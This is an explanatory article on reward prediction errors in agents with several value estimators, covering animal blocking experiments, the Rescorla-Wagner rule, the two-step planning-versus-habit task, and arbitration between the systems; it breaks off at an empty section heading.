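# Prediction error relative to which estimator: learning in agents with several value systems

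## What a prediction error is measured against

A prediction error is the difference between an outcome and an earlier prediction of it. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning, where it explains how a rat comes to expect food after a light, or a shock after a noise. Neuroscientists use it to interpret the firing of dopamine neurons (midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine), and computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the training of programs through reward. The basic account is much the same in all three fields. After each outcome, the prediction shifts by some fraction of the error, so learning stops when the error is zero.

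That account assumes a single prediction. Brains and artificial agents often hold several predictions of the same future reward, and these can disagree, as when a person's habits and plans put different values on the same move. Even in a bird's small brain, an unpleasant event can correct one stored value without changing another. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, describe an experiment on songbirds by Murdoch and colleagues. Flashes of strobe light taught the birds to avoid a place but did not change their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not their preference for places.

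### Value, target and error

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state, or situation, is the future reward expected from it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Actions can also have values. An estimator is anything in an agent that holds a prediction of future reward, such as a table of stored numbers, one output of a neural network or a group of neurons.

To compute an error, a learning rule takes a number from an estimator (the prediction) and subtracts it from another number (the target). The result is a reward prediction error, and it is positive when things go better than that prediction implied. The most obvious target is the return, meaning all the reward that actually arrives afterwards. The trouble with the return is that the agent has to wait for it. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the reward just received plus the estimated value of the state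 the agent has just reached:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the prediction for the old state s, r is the reward received on leaving it, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the new state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The target is r + γV(s′), and δ is the temporal-difference error. The estimator then moves by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

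new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

Suppose an agent in a maze values its present corridor at 0.5. It walks to a junction, receives no reward on the way, and values the junction at 0.8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the error is 0.22. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the value of the corridor rises to 0.522. It rises without any reward because the junction's discounted value is higher than the corridor's previous value.

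If a reward of 1 arrives on the next step and nothing follows it, the discounted return from the corridor is 0.9. The same prediction is then off by 0.4 against the return, instead of 0.22 against the temporal-difference target. Both figures are correct, but they use different targets. The temporal-difference target also contains a prediction, V(s′), which need not come from the same estimator as V(s). An agent with two estimators could take the target from one and the prediction from the other, and the resulting error would measure their disagreement as much as what happened in the maze.

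### "Fully predicted" by which estimator

When researchers write that a reward was fully predicted and therefore produced no error, as they often do, they need to specify which estimator they mean if the agent has more than one.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, so the target is 1. Estimator A predicted 1 and estimator B predicted 0.4. If each estimator learns from its own error, A has an error of 0 and doesn't change. B has an error of 0.6 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, rises to 0.46. The same reward was fully predicted relative to A and surprising relative to B.

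With a pooled error, the learning rule averages the two predictions to get 0.7 and uses the resulting error of 0.3 to update both estimators. A rises from 1.0 to 1.03 and B from 0.4 to 0.43. B improves, though more slowly than it would have with its own error, but A, which had predicted the reward exactly, now overestimates it.

More trials do not fix this, because both estimators receive the same update each time and the gap of 0.6 between them never closes. The updates stop when the average reaches 1, which leaves A at 1.3 and B at 0.7. If the agent adds the two initial predictions instead of averaging them, the sum is 1.4 and the error is −0.4, so both estimators go down, including the one that was already too low.

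| Rule | Error applied to A | Error applied to B | After one reward | After many rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0 | 0.6 | A 1.00, B 0.46 | A 1.0, B 1.0 |
| Pooled, from the average | 0.3 | 0.3 | A 1.03, B 0.43 | A 1.3, B 0.7 |
| Pooled, from the sum | −0.4 | −0.4 | A 0.96, B 0.36 | A 0.8, B 0.2 |

Pooling works if the agent acts on the combined estimate, because that is the estimate that has to be accurate, and both pooled rules eventually make it so. It also requires less record-keeping, since one signal can go to every estimator without tracking which of them caused the error. Pooling does harm when something later relies on A or B alone. A's value of 0.8 is fine as a contribution to a sum, but it is a poor forecast of the whole reward.

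To identify a prediction error, we therefore need to know whose prediction is subtracted, what the target is, and what the difference changes. In the example, the target was always 1, but A rose, fell or stayed the same depending on whose prediction was subtracted and what the difference changed.

### Blocking

Psychologists encountered the problem well before anyone described it in terms of estimators. In their version, the estimators are cues, such as a light and a noise, and each cue has some strength as a predictor of what follows.

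In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. During the sessions, he sometimes switched on a noise, a light or both for three minutes, followed by a half-second shock. A rat that expects the shock stops pressing, so Kamin measured expectation by a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the cue made no difference, and a ratio near .00 means that the rat almost stopped pressing. Each group received a different sequence of cue-and-shock trials and was then tested with a single cue and no shock. The table gives the median ratio on the first test with the light.

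| Training, every trial ending in shock | Ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light together | .05 |
| 16 of noise, then 8 of noise and light together | .45 |
| 24 of noise, never the light | .44 |
| 8 of noise and light together, then 16 of noise | .25 |

Rats normally learned to fear the light strongly after eight pairings with shock. Rats that had first been trained with the noise showed about as little fear of the light after the same eight pairings as rats that had never seen it paired with anything. Psychologists call this blocking. Rats that had the compound trials first and the noise trials afterwards did show some fear of the light, so the order of training mattered. When Kamin swapped the roles of light and noise, the light blocked the noise just as completely.

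Rats trained with the noise did notice the light, at least on the first compound trial, which ruled out Kamin's first guess that they were too busy with the noise to notice it. Among 153 of these rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 when the light was first added, before the shock could have had any effect. Another possibility was that the light gained no strength because the noise already predicted the shock. To make the light informative, Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the compound trials began, and the ratio to the light fell to .14. The stronger shock alone does not explain this result, because rats that had 4 milliamperes from the start still showed blocking, with a ratio of .36. To account for all these results, Kamin proposed that a shock strengthens a cue only if the shock "surprises" the animal.

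Whether the shock was surprising depends on which prediction it is compared with. The light had predicted nothing, so every shock on the compound trials was unexpected relative to the light alone, and the light should have gained strength as fast as any new cue. The shock was expected only relative to the noise, or to the noise and light together.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the second reading into a formula in 1972. Todd and Holmes (2022), in *How common is a common error term*, give it as:

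ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in one cue's strength on a trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which serves as the target. ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. Because the error is calculated from the summed strength, it is a pooled error, usually called a common error term, as in the last row of the first table.

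Todd and Holmes simulate blocking with λ = 100 and a combined learning rate of 0.3. A first cue trained alone for ten trials reaches a strength of about 97. When a new cue joins it, the error is only about 3, so the new cue gains less than 1 on the first compound trial and can never gain more than about 1.4 in total. Without the earlier training, the two cues share the available strength and end at 50 each. If the error is calculated from the new cue's strength alone instead of ΣV, the new cue has an error of 100 on its first trial and climbs to 97 in ten trials, as though the old cue were absent.

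Subramanian and colleagues note that temporal-difference learning descends from this rule. The older rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it does not account for timing within the trial or for how one cue can come to predict another. The temporal-difference target accounts for both. However, V(s) in the temporal-difference formula can be a sum over many cues or the output of a single estimator, so this lineage does not settle whether to pool predictions.

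### Does blocking show that the error is pooled?

Blocking does not by itself show that animals learn from a pooled error. Pearce and Hall (1980) set out two ways of explaining a failure to learn about a cue: the outcome may have become less effective at producing learning, or the cue may have become harder to learn about. A pooled error is an explanation of the first kind, while Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory is one of the second. It gives every cue a separate error, λ − V, the difference between the outcome and that cue's own prediction, and multiplies that error by the attention the cue receives. Attention to a cue falls when another cue predicts the outcome better. The light in Kamin's blocking experiment would then have a large error throughout, but the rats would stop learning from that error as their attention to the light fell.

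The two accounts make different predictions about the first compound trial. In Mackintosh's theory, attention changes only after a trial ends, so learning about the light should be normal on the first trial and blocked from then on. With a pooled error, rats should learn almost nothing about the light even on the first trial. Kamin found some learning about the light, all of it traceable to the first compound trial. In later training with the light alone, rats that had received one compound trial did as well as rats that had received eight (a median ratio of .28 for both, against .38 for rats with none). This looks more like the pattern Mackintosh's theory predicts, but Kamin's comparison does not show whether the first-trial gain was normal or much smaller. Later experimenters found blocking after a single compound trial, which favours the pooled error.

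A sharper test uses a prediction that separate errors cannot produce. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, reports an experiment from the same laboratory by Lattal and Nakajima. They trained rats with a light and two sounds, each presented alone and followed by a food pellet, until the rats reliably put their heads into the food tray at every cue. They then presented the light and one of the sounds together, followed by the same single pellet, and left out the other sound.

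The sound had always predicted one pellet, and one pellet came, so its separate error was zero. No amount of attention could make a zero error weaken the sound. But the summed prediction for the sound and light was two pellets, so the pooled error was strongly negative. In the final test, the rats still responded well to the sound that had not been paired with the light, and far less to the sound that had. Psychologists call this loss of strength in a cue that is still followed by exactly the food it predicted overexpectation. It is the best evidence in this group of experiments that at least part of the error comes from a pooled prediction.

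Pooling also occurs with outcomes other than food and shock. Todd and Holmes review an experiment in which rats first learned, without reward, that one neutral stimulus signalled another. The rats then learned less about an added signal for that second stimulus. This difference appeared later, after the second stimulus had been paired with food. In the first phase, the rats were predicting which stimulus would come next. The corresponding error is a state prediction error, which is a world model's error about which state follows, regardless of reward.

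### When two cues share a trial but not a change

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also implies that if two equally noticeable cues appear together, their associative strengths should change by the same amount, whatever their histories, because both cues receive the same error. Rescorla later challenged this implication.

Rescorla tested this in rats and pigeons by presenting two cues together. Cue A had been trained as a signal for food, and cue B as an inhibitor, a signal that food would not come when it otherwise would. If A has a strength of 1, B has a strength of −1, and the target is 1, the strengths sum to 0. Under a pooled error, both cues then have an error of 1 and rise equally. Under separate errors, A has an error of 0 and B has an error of 2.

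Changes to A and B are hard to compare because A and B start at opposite ends of the scale, and an extra peck at one end may not reflect the same amount of learning as an extra peck at the other. In *The Mechanics of Associative Change*, Le Pelley and McLaren (2001) explain how Rescorla solved this problem. He trained a second signal, C, exactly like A, and a second inhibitor, D, exactly like B. He then followed the compound AB with food and compared the animals' responses to AD and BC. Before the AB trials, the two test pairs were equal, since each contained one signal and one inhibitor. If A and B changed equally, the pairs would remain equal. If B gained more, the animals would respond more to BC than to AD.

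Responding was stronger to BC. When Rescorla left out the food after the compound, A lost more than B. In both cases the cue whose own prediction was further from the outcome changed more, as expected if each cue has a separate error. Another experiment, with a neutral cue in place of the inhibitor, gave the same pattern. Rescorla described the flaw in the pooled rule as potentially quite damaging and proposed a mixed rule, with one error from all the cues together and another from each cue alone.

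Le Pelley and McLaren then ran the same design with 20 people, who played a doctor working out which foods caused a patient's allergic reactions, and got the opposite result. After the AB trials the participants rated AD above BC, which means that A, the cue that already predicted the outcome correctly, had gained more than B. The difference was statistically significant but not large (F(1,19) = 5.87, p < 0.05), and the task was very different from a pigeon pecking for grain. Mackintosh suggested to them that the amount of training could reconcile the two findings. On this account, A has no error left after long training, so only B can change, whereas after short training both cues can still change and attention favours A. That is possible, but the suggestion came after the result, and a theory compatible with either outcome gains little support from these findings.

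Neither result supports the idea that all cues change equally. This counts against a pooled error only if learning rates are also assumed to be equal. If a cue's history alters its learning rate, one shared error can produce unequal changes in either direction. A suitably curved relation between learning and behaviour could also make equal changes look unequal in this sort of test. The results on overexpectation and on opposed cues are therefore compatible, because the prediction that sets the error may be pooled, at least in part, while the change the error produces depends on the cue.

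A prediction error also depends on what counts as a prediction. Navarro, Dwyer and Honey (2023), in *Prediction error in models of adaptive behavior*, gave 32 rats one lever that appeared before food and another that appeared after it. Under standard learning rules, the second lever should come to signal that no food is coming. When the levers later appeared without food, the rats went to the food tray about equally often for both. In the model that Navarro and colleagues favour, the animal learns two links, one from lever to food and one from food to lever, each with its own error. Both links grow whichever event comes first, but the order affects how the rats show what they have learned. They pressed the lever that came before food more than the one that came after it.

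### Zero error and zero expected update

In Kamin's experiments, the shock followed every training trial, so a prediction was accurate only if its error was zero. When outcomes are uncertain, an accurate prediction can still leave an error on individual trials.

Suppose a reward of 1 arrives half the time and nothing arrives otherwise. The correct value is 0.5, but an estimator with that value is still wrong by 0.5 every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate moves to 0.55 after a reward and to 0.45 after an omission. The expected update is the average change over all possible outcomes from the current estimate, and here it is zero. An estimator has nothing systematic left to learn when its expected update is zero, however large its individual errors.

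An estimator that predicts 1 in the same situation has an error of zero on rewarded trials and −1 on the other half, so its expected update is −0.05 and its prediction tends to fall. Anyone who looked only at the rewarded trials would wrongly conclude that it had finished learning.

A pooled prediction error can hide disagreement between estimators. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5, estimator A predicts 1, estimator B predicts 0, and the learning rule updates both using the error of their average prediction. The average is correct, so the expected update is zero, and A and B will tend to stay near where they are, with A too high and B too low. If each were updated by its own error, both would drift to 0.5. The spread is not always a fault, since a population of neurons with differing predictions could carry information about how uncertain the reward is. But an experimenter who averages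 the pooled error over many trials will get about zero both from this pair and from a single estimator that predicts 0.5, so telling them apart requires measuring A's and B's predictions separately.

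## Planning and habit in the two-step task

An experimenter can measure two predictions separately only by making them disagree. This is possible with plans and habits because news can change a plan at once, while a habit usually needs new experience to change. For example, a commuter who has crossed the same bridge for years has a stored sense that it is the quick way to work. When the radio announces roadworks on the bridge, the commuter can work out that the tunnel is now faster, but the stored sense doesn't change, and the commuter may still take the lane for the bridge.

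In reinforcement learning, a model-free system stores a cached value. It updates this value step by step through prediction errors and keeps no record of where the value came from. A model-based system represents which states tend to follow which actions and the values of those states. It uses this model to compute an inferred value when a choice comes up.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-Based Influences on Humans’ Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, designed a game in which the two values repeatedly differ. Psychologists usually call it the two-step or two-stage task. Daw and colleagues wanted to know which system people use to choose, and which prediction goes into a much-studied error signal in the brain.

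### How the task works

On each trial, the player makes two choices. The first is between two symbols, A and B, which in the experiment were Tibetan characters that meant nothing to the players. This choice leads to one of two second-stage states, X or Y, which differ in colour. A leads to X 70% of the time and to Y 30% of the time, and B has the opposite odds. The more likely result is called a common transition and the less likely one a rare transition. In either state, the player chooses between two more options and receives either money or nothing.

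The 70/30 odds stay fixed, but each of the four second-stage options has its own chance of paying, which drifts by a small random step after every trial and stays between 25% and 75%. The players therefore always have something new to learn. Before the experiment, Daw and colleagues told them that these chances would drift and that each first-stage symbol led mostly to one state, but not which symbol led where.

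### A reward after a rare transition

Suppose the player picks A, lands in Y by a rare transition, and wins money there. Should the next pick be A again?

Let every option start with a value of 0.5, let the win count as 1, and let the learning rate be 0.4. The winning option in Y then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A planner who knows the odds can work out what this does to the first choice:

- A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56.
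- B is now worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

The planner should switch to B, which is the better way back to Y. The model-free system has no transition odds, so it raises the cached value of A because the player picked A and then received money. If half of the error at the payout counts towards the first pick, the cached value of A rises to 0.6 while that of B stays at 0.5, and the model-free system favours picking A again.

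Both systems have raised the value of A, but they rank A and B differently. A's cached value is 0.1 higher than B's, while its inferred value is 0.08 lower. Players' next choices depend on this comparison, so each system produces a different pattern of choices.

| Last trial | Cached values favour | Inferred values favour |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, money | the same symbol | the same symbol |
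| Common transition, no money | the other symbol | the other symbol |
| Rare transition, money | the same symbol | the other symbol |
| Rare transition, no money | the other symbol | the same symbol |

The model-free and model-based systems favor the same first choice after common transitions, so only rare transitions distinguish them. A purely model-free player is more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, whichever transition led to it, whereas the effect of a win on a purely model-based player depends on that transition.

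### One arrival, two errors

The two systems can also have different prediction errors in this task. Suppose X is worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.2. The inferred value of A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and after many trials the cached value of A is also about 0.62. Then Y improves to 0.8, and the player discovers this by picking B for a while. The inferred value of A is now 0.8, since both places it leads to are worth 0.8. The cached value is still about 0.62, because the model-free system changes the value of a first pick only after the player makes that pick.

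Now the player picks A and reaches X. No money has arrived yet, so the target is the value of X, 0.8. The error is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 relative to the inferred value, which matched the target, and 0.8 − 0.62 = +0.18 relative to the cached value, which was too low.

An error of +0.18 can occur even when the cached value is up to date. Before Y improved, reaching X from A already gave +0.18, and reaching Y gave 0.2 − 0.62 = −0.42. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel (0.7 × 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.42 = 0), so the expected update was zero and the cached value was correct. After the improvement, reaching Y also gives +0.18, so the errors no longer cancel and the cached value will climb towards 0.8.

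At the second stage, only the payout remains to be predicted, so a planner and a model-free learner need the same value. Daw and colleagues set the two values equal there in their methods supplement. The two systems therefore share one target on arrival at X, as in the example, and differ only in the prediction they subtract from it. Because their errors at the payout are identical, anyone looking for the difference in the brain has to look at the moment of arrival.

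### What the players did

Daw and colleagues had 17 adults play 201 trials each in a brain scanner. A win made players more likely to repeat the first pick (p < 1e-8), as cached values predict, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 5e-5), as inferred values predict. The effect of reward was reliable in 14 of the 17 players and its dependence on the transition in 10, with both reliable in 7.

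To put numbers on the mixture, Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model to each player's choices. It runs both systems side by side and combines their values for the first pick:

combined value = w × inferred value + (1 − w) × cached value

The weight w on model-based values ranges from 0 for a purely model-free learner to 1 for a pure planner. Its median across players was 0.39, and the middle half of players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Another parameter, with a median of 0.57, sets how much of the error at the payout directly updates the cached value of the first pick. The rest of the update to that value came from the error on arrival at the second stage.

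Across the group, the hybrid model fitted clearly better than either system alone. In individual tests, it fitted significantly better than the pure planner for 14 players, but significantly better than the purely model-free learner for only 5. The evidence for some planning therefore comes more from the group result than from most individual players.

The weight w describes how the two systems combine during choice. In the hybrid model, the cached value still learns from its own prediction error, regardless of what the planner predicts. Most researchers assumed that the brain worked this way.

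### The error signal in the striatum

The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, receives input from dopamine neurons. Functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen, had repeatedly shown a signal there that tracks reward prediction errors. On the standard account, this signal belonged to the model-free system, so it should have reflected errors relative to cached values, even in people who chose partly by planning.

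To test this, Daw and colleagues computed two series of numbers from each player's trials. The first was the error relative to the cached value. The second, which they called the difference regressor, was the error relative to the inferred value minus the error relative to the cached value. On arrival at X in the example above, the first is +0.18 and the second is 0 − 0.18 = −0.18. The value of X cancels, so the difference regressor equals the cached value of the first pick minus its inferred value. If the striatum used only cached values, the first series would account for the signal and the second would explain nothing more.

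Both series correlated with activity in the same part of the ventral striatum, so a prediction somewhere between the two values fitted the signal better than the cached value did. The more a player's choices relied on planning, the more the difference regressor contributed in the right ventral striatum (r² = 0.28, p = 0.027). This correlation is modest and comes from 17 people, though it links two quite different measurements. The result in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, was similar but weaker.

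Daw and colleagues also examined activity at the start of each trial, when it should reflect how good the coming pick looks. On trials when a player repeated the previous first pick, activity was higher after a win than after a loss (p < 0.005), which fits cached values. If inferred values also contributed, the effect of the win should have depended on the previous transition, but this dependence was not significant across the group (p > 0.4). Its size did correlate with planning across players (r² = 0.32, p = 0.017), which Daw and colleagues took as confirmation. The correlation supports a difference between planners and others, but it doesn't show that activity at that moment reflected inferred values in the average player. With so few players, the null result isn't strong evidence that it didn't.

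A more basic limit is that the scan cannot distinguish a single pooled error from two separate errors in neighbouring cells. With w at 0.39, the combined prediction for A in the example is 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.62 = 0.69, and the error on reaching X is 0.11. Suppose instead that one set of neurons has an error of 0 relative to the inferred value and another has an error of 0.18 relative to the cached value. If the scanner blends them in the proportions 39 to 61, it also measures 0.11. The two cases always match, because the error of a weighted average is the weighted average of the errors. Daw and colleagues point out that the striatal signal probably mixes dopamine with input from the cortex, and that the model-based part might not come from dopamine.

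The distinction matters for learning because a pooled error, as in the earlier examples, can leave one value with an error that offsets the error in another. If the planner wrongly valued A at 0.9, the pooled error would average zero once the cached value reached about 0.74, below the correct 0.8.

Later critics argue that flaws in analyses of this kind probably produced the mixed signal in the striatum. Using methods they consider more appropriate, they found no model-free error there.

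### An error the planner does not learn from

In this study, "model-based reward prediction error" means only the error one would get by subtracting inferred values. The name could suggest that this error trains the model-based system, but Daw and colleagues state explicitly that a planner does not learn from it and that it played no part in their account of the players' choices.

The example before Y improved shows why. The planner had the correct probability of reaching X from A, 70%, and correctly valued A at 0.62. Reaching X produced an error of +0.18, but raising the value of A in response would have made it wrong, because that value already reflected how often A leads to X. A planner has to learn how often each state follows each pick and how much reward each state gives. It can learn the probabilities from errors about which state comes next, and it learns the rewards from the error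 at the outcome, which in this task is the same for both systems. It then calculates the value of A from these estimates.

An error relative to an inferred value could still train a policy. Many models of reward learning have a critic, which estimates value, and a policy, which picks actions and changes in response to the critic's errors. Daw and colleagues suggest that the critic might use inferred values, at least in part, while the policy stays model-free. The policy would then gradually come to match the planner's choices, so the agent could later make them without planning. In the example after Y improved, a critic with the cached value of 0.62 would strengthen the tendency to pick A when the player reached X, whereas a critic with the inferred value of 0.8 would leave that tendency unchanged.

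On this proposal, the two systems exchange information before the agent faces a choice. Later work has moved toward this view. According to *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, researchers long agreed that the systems interact only when a decision is made, but recent findings favour interaction during learning.

### Planners with the wrong model

These analyses all assume that a planner in the task uses the right model. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare began to doubt this when a two-stage task they had built to study habits produced negative effects of reward that neither system could explain. As they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story in which the rare transitions had a cause, such as strong winds that sometimes forced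 a magic carpet to land on the wrong mountain. They expected this to reduce confusion, but the evidence of model-free learning also disappeared on average, which they had not expected.

In a conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported testing 45 people on two versions of the story, with the same transition odds and payoffs as the original. The median weight on planning was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a replication by Wouter Kool and colleagues with 206 people.

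The poster also shows how a pure planner can look like a hybrid. One simulated player only plans, but it learns faster about second-stage options after a common transition (a learning rate of 0.8) than after a rare one (0.2). If all the options start at 0.5 again, a win in X after a common transition raises the winning option to 0.9 and puts the inferred value of A 0.16 above that of B. A win in Y after a rare transition raises the winning option only to 0.6 and puts A 0.04 below B. With equal learning rates, the two effects would be the same size and cancel. With unequal ones, a win on balance favours repeating the first pick, which is the mark of a cached value, although this player has none for A or B. A second simulated player wrongly assumes that one of the first symbols is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. When Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the standard hybrid model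 to either player, the result was a mixture of planning and habit.

The choices of actual players hinted at the same thing. In the spaceship version of the story, different opening screens could have the same meaning. A cached value belongs to a particular screen, so if habit drove the choices, a win should have had less effect when the next trial opened with a different screen. The effect was about as strong either way, which suggests a faulty plan more than a habit.

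*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that people given detailed instructions show little, if any, influence from simple model-free learning, and that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. On this view, the division into model-free and model-based learning is too simple to capture the variety of models people make up.

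The objection applies to the errors as well as to the choices. Suppose a player has no cached values and believes that A leads to X only half the time. If X is worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.2, this player infers a value of 0.5 for A, so reaching X gives an error of 0.3. A researcher who assumes that all planners know the true odds will compute an inferred value of 0.62 and an error of 0.18. The researcher may then attribute the remaining 0.12 to a second estimator, although it comes from the player's wrong belief about the odds.

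Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that a model-free strategy can also look model-based under certain conditions, and that seemingly harmless changes to the task can cause this. The task needs chance to separate the strategies, but the more chance there is, the less worthwhile planning becomes. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* adds that slight changes to the design can alter the pattern each strategy produces, so the patterns in the table above do not hold for every version of the task. A pattern of repeating and switching identifies an estimator only if the researcher correctly understands the rest of the player's reasoning.

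### Replies and newer versions of the task

In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people. Better instructions strengthened planning, as Feher da Silva and Hare had found, but a significant effect of reward remained. Excluding people who had failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference.

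Another 59 people played with each symbol always on the same side of the screen, so that picking it always took the same finger movement. Reward had a stronger effect on their choices than on the other group's, although the fitted weight on planning was practically the same in both. A questionnaire can miss a misconception, so some people in either group may have planned with a wrong model of the task. But it is hard to see why fixing a symbol's position would give anyone a wrong model, while it should certainly help a habit that ties a symbol to a movement. Misconceptions can still mimic a cached value, but these results cast doubt on the stronger claim that people given good instructions rely only on planning.

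A variant of the task avoids the trouble with rare transitions by making every transition certain. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used such a variant with 140 students in *When models matter*. Each trial opens with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one, and the amount of treasure on each planet drifts over time. If a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and finds a lot of treasure, the inferred value of the red-bound ship in the second pair rises at once, because it goes to the same place. Its cached value doesn't change, since the player hasn't chosen it. Planning therefore appears in players' choices when they use what they learned from one pair to choose from the other.

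For half of the students, the pair changed on 80% of the first 125 trials, and for the rest it stayed the same on 80%. In a second phase that was identical for everyone, the students who had seen more changes planned more (a moderate difference, d = 0.4), although nobody had told them about the frequencies. The balance between the systems is therefore partly learned. This version of the task removes any confusion about rare transitions, but a student who forgets where one pair of ships goes will still look model-free. The planner in Held and colleagues' model also uses the model-free system's planet values, so here too the two estimators differ only at the first stage.

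Single-neuron recordings avoid some of the blending of neural signals in a brain scan. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) made such recordings in monkeys performing the two-step task, in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*. Neurons in the caudate, another part of the striatum, carried value estimates for the available choices. These estimates flipped after a rare transition, as expected if the monkeys used their knowledge of the task's structure.

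The striatal regions also responded to the current reward and the previous one with opposite signs, which Miranda and colleagues interpret as a model-free prediction error. A prediction error should show this pattern, because past rewards raise the prediction, which is subtracted from the current reward. But an inferred value can also rise with past rewards, so opposite signs alone do not show whether the neurons subtract a cached value or an inferred one. The flip after a rare transition is harder to explain with cached values, and it occurred in a region that many researchers consider part of the model-free system.

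## How an agent decides which system to trust

In the two-step task, the weight w describes how much a player planned over a whole session. It does not explain how a brain could set that weight, or why the same animal plans early in training and acts from habit later. Arbitration, the process that sets how much each system counts in a choice, should presumably favour the system that predicts reward more accurately. But the agent doesn't know the true values, so it has to judge accuracy indirectly.

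### The less uncertain system takes control

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, tried to explain results from experiments on hungry rats. In these experiments, a rat learns to press a lever that delivers food to a tray, and then to collect the food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and then measures how often the rat presses when no food follows, so that it can't learn the food's new value by pressing.

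After moderate training, rats press much less for the unwanted food, as a planner would. After extensive training they keep pressing, as expected from a cached value. But rats that have learned two actions for two different foods still adjust after extensive training. Rats also keep adjusting their visits to the tray, the last step before eating, although Daw, Niv and Dayan find this evidence less persuasive.

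In their model, each system estimates the value of every action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the agent chooses using the estimate from the less uncertain system. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, which is different from risk. Suppose a lever pays out half the time. After one payout in two presses, an agent that began by considering every payout rate equally likely estimates the rate at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 100 payouts in 200 presses, the estimate is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.035. The agent is now much less uncertain about the payout rate, although the risk on the next press is the same.

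The planner uses experience efficiently, because one observation can change the inferred value of every action that leads to the observed state. However, planning in any realistic task requires shortcuts, and each further step it looks ahead adds some inaccuracy. The model-free system only looks up a number, so it adds little inaccuracy when choosing. But it learns slowly, because value spreads back from the reward step by step and early estimates build on other early estimates. Both systems also allow for changes in the task, so old observations lose relevance and neither system ever becomes completely certain.

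These assumptions reproduce the pattern in the rats. Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain. Later, the cached value of the lever press becomes more certain than the planner's estimate, because the planner needs an extra step of search to evaluate the press. The visit to the tray needs less search, so the planner keeps control of it. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more possibilities. This hurts the cached system more because it learns more slowly, so the planner again keeps control. Daw, Niv and Dayan aimed to explain the qualitative pattern, not to match the numbers closely. Their simulations show that the explanation can work, but not that a rat's brain computes variances.

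### Two errors in the same brain

Arbitration loses much of its point if it takes as much computation as the planning it is meant to avoid, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) note in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*. Tracking each system's recent errors takes less computation. The natural measure of error is the reward prediction error for the model-free system and the state prediction error for the planner. The state prediction error equals 1 minus the probability that the planner's model assigned to the state that followed. If the model assigns a probability of 70% to state X and 30% to state Y, reaching X produces a state prediction error of 0.3 and reaching Y produces one of 0.7.

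In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) looked for reward prediction errors and state prediction errors in the brains of 18 people. On each trial, participants made two choices to move through a tree of abstract pictures, with transition probabilities of 70% and 30%. The first session of 80 trials offered no money, and the screen told participants which button to press, so only state prediction errors could occur. Participants then learned whether each final picture was worth 0, 10 or 25 cents, and chose freely for another 80 trials.

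A model-free learner would have learned nothing from the first session and would have had to guess at the start of the second. Of the 18 participants, 13 made the better first choice, which is only just significant (p < 0.05, one-tailed). Their later choices gave stronger evidence. When Gläscher and colleagues shuffled the order of the first-session trials and refitted their model, it fit the choices less well with 99.6% of the shuffled orders than with the real one. The participants had evidently learned from the particular transitions they saw.

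State prediction errors correlated with activity in the intraparietal sulcus, towards the back of the brain, and in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, where the researchers found no effect of state prediction errors even at a lenient threshold. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) reports a similar division in 28 people, with state prediction errors in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the insula.

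Gläscher and colleagues modeled the choices in the second session with a hybrid model like the one for the two-step task. The weight on planning started at about 0.63 and halved roughly every eight trials. Because this decline depended only on the trial number, the model described a shift from planning to habit but didn't explain why it happened.

### Reliability as a record of recent errors

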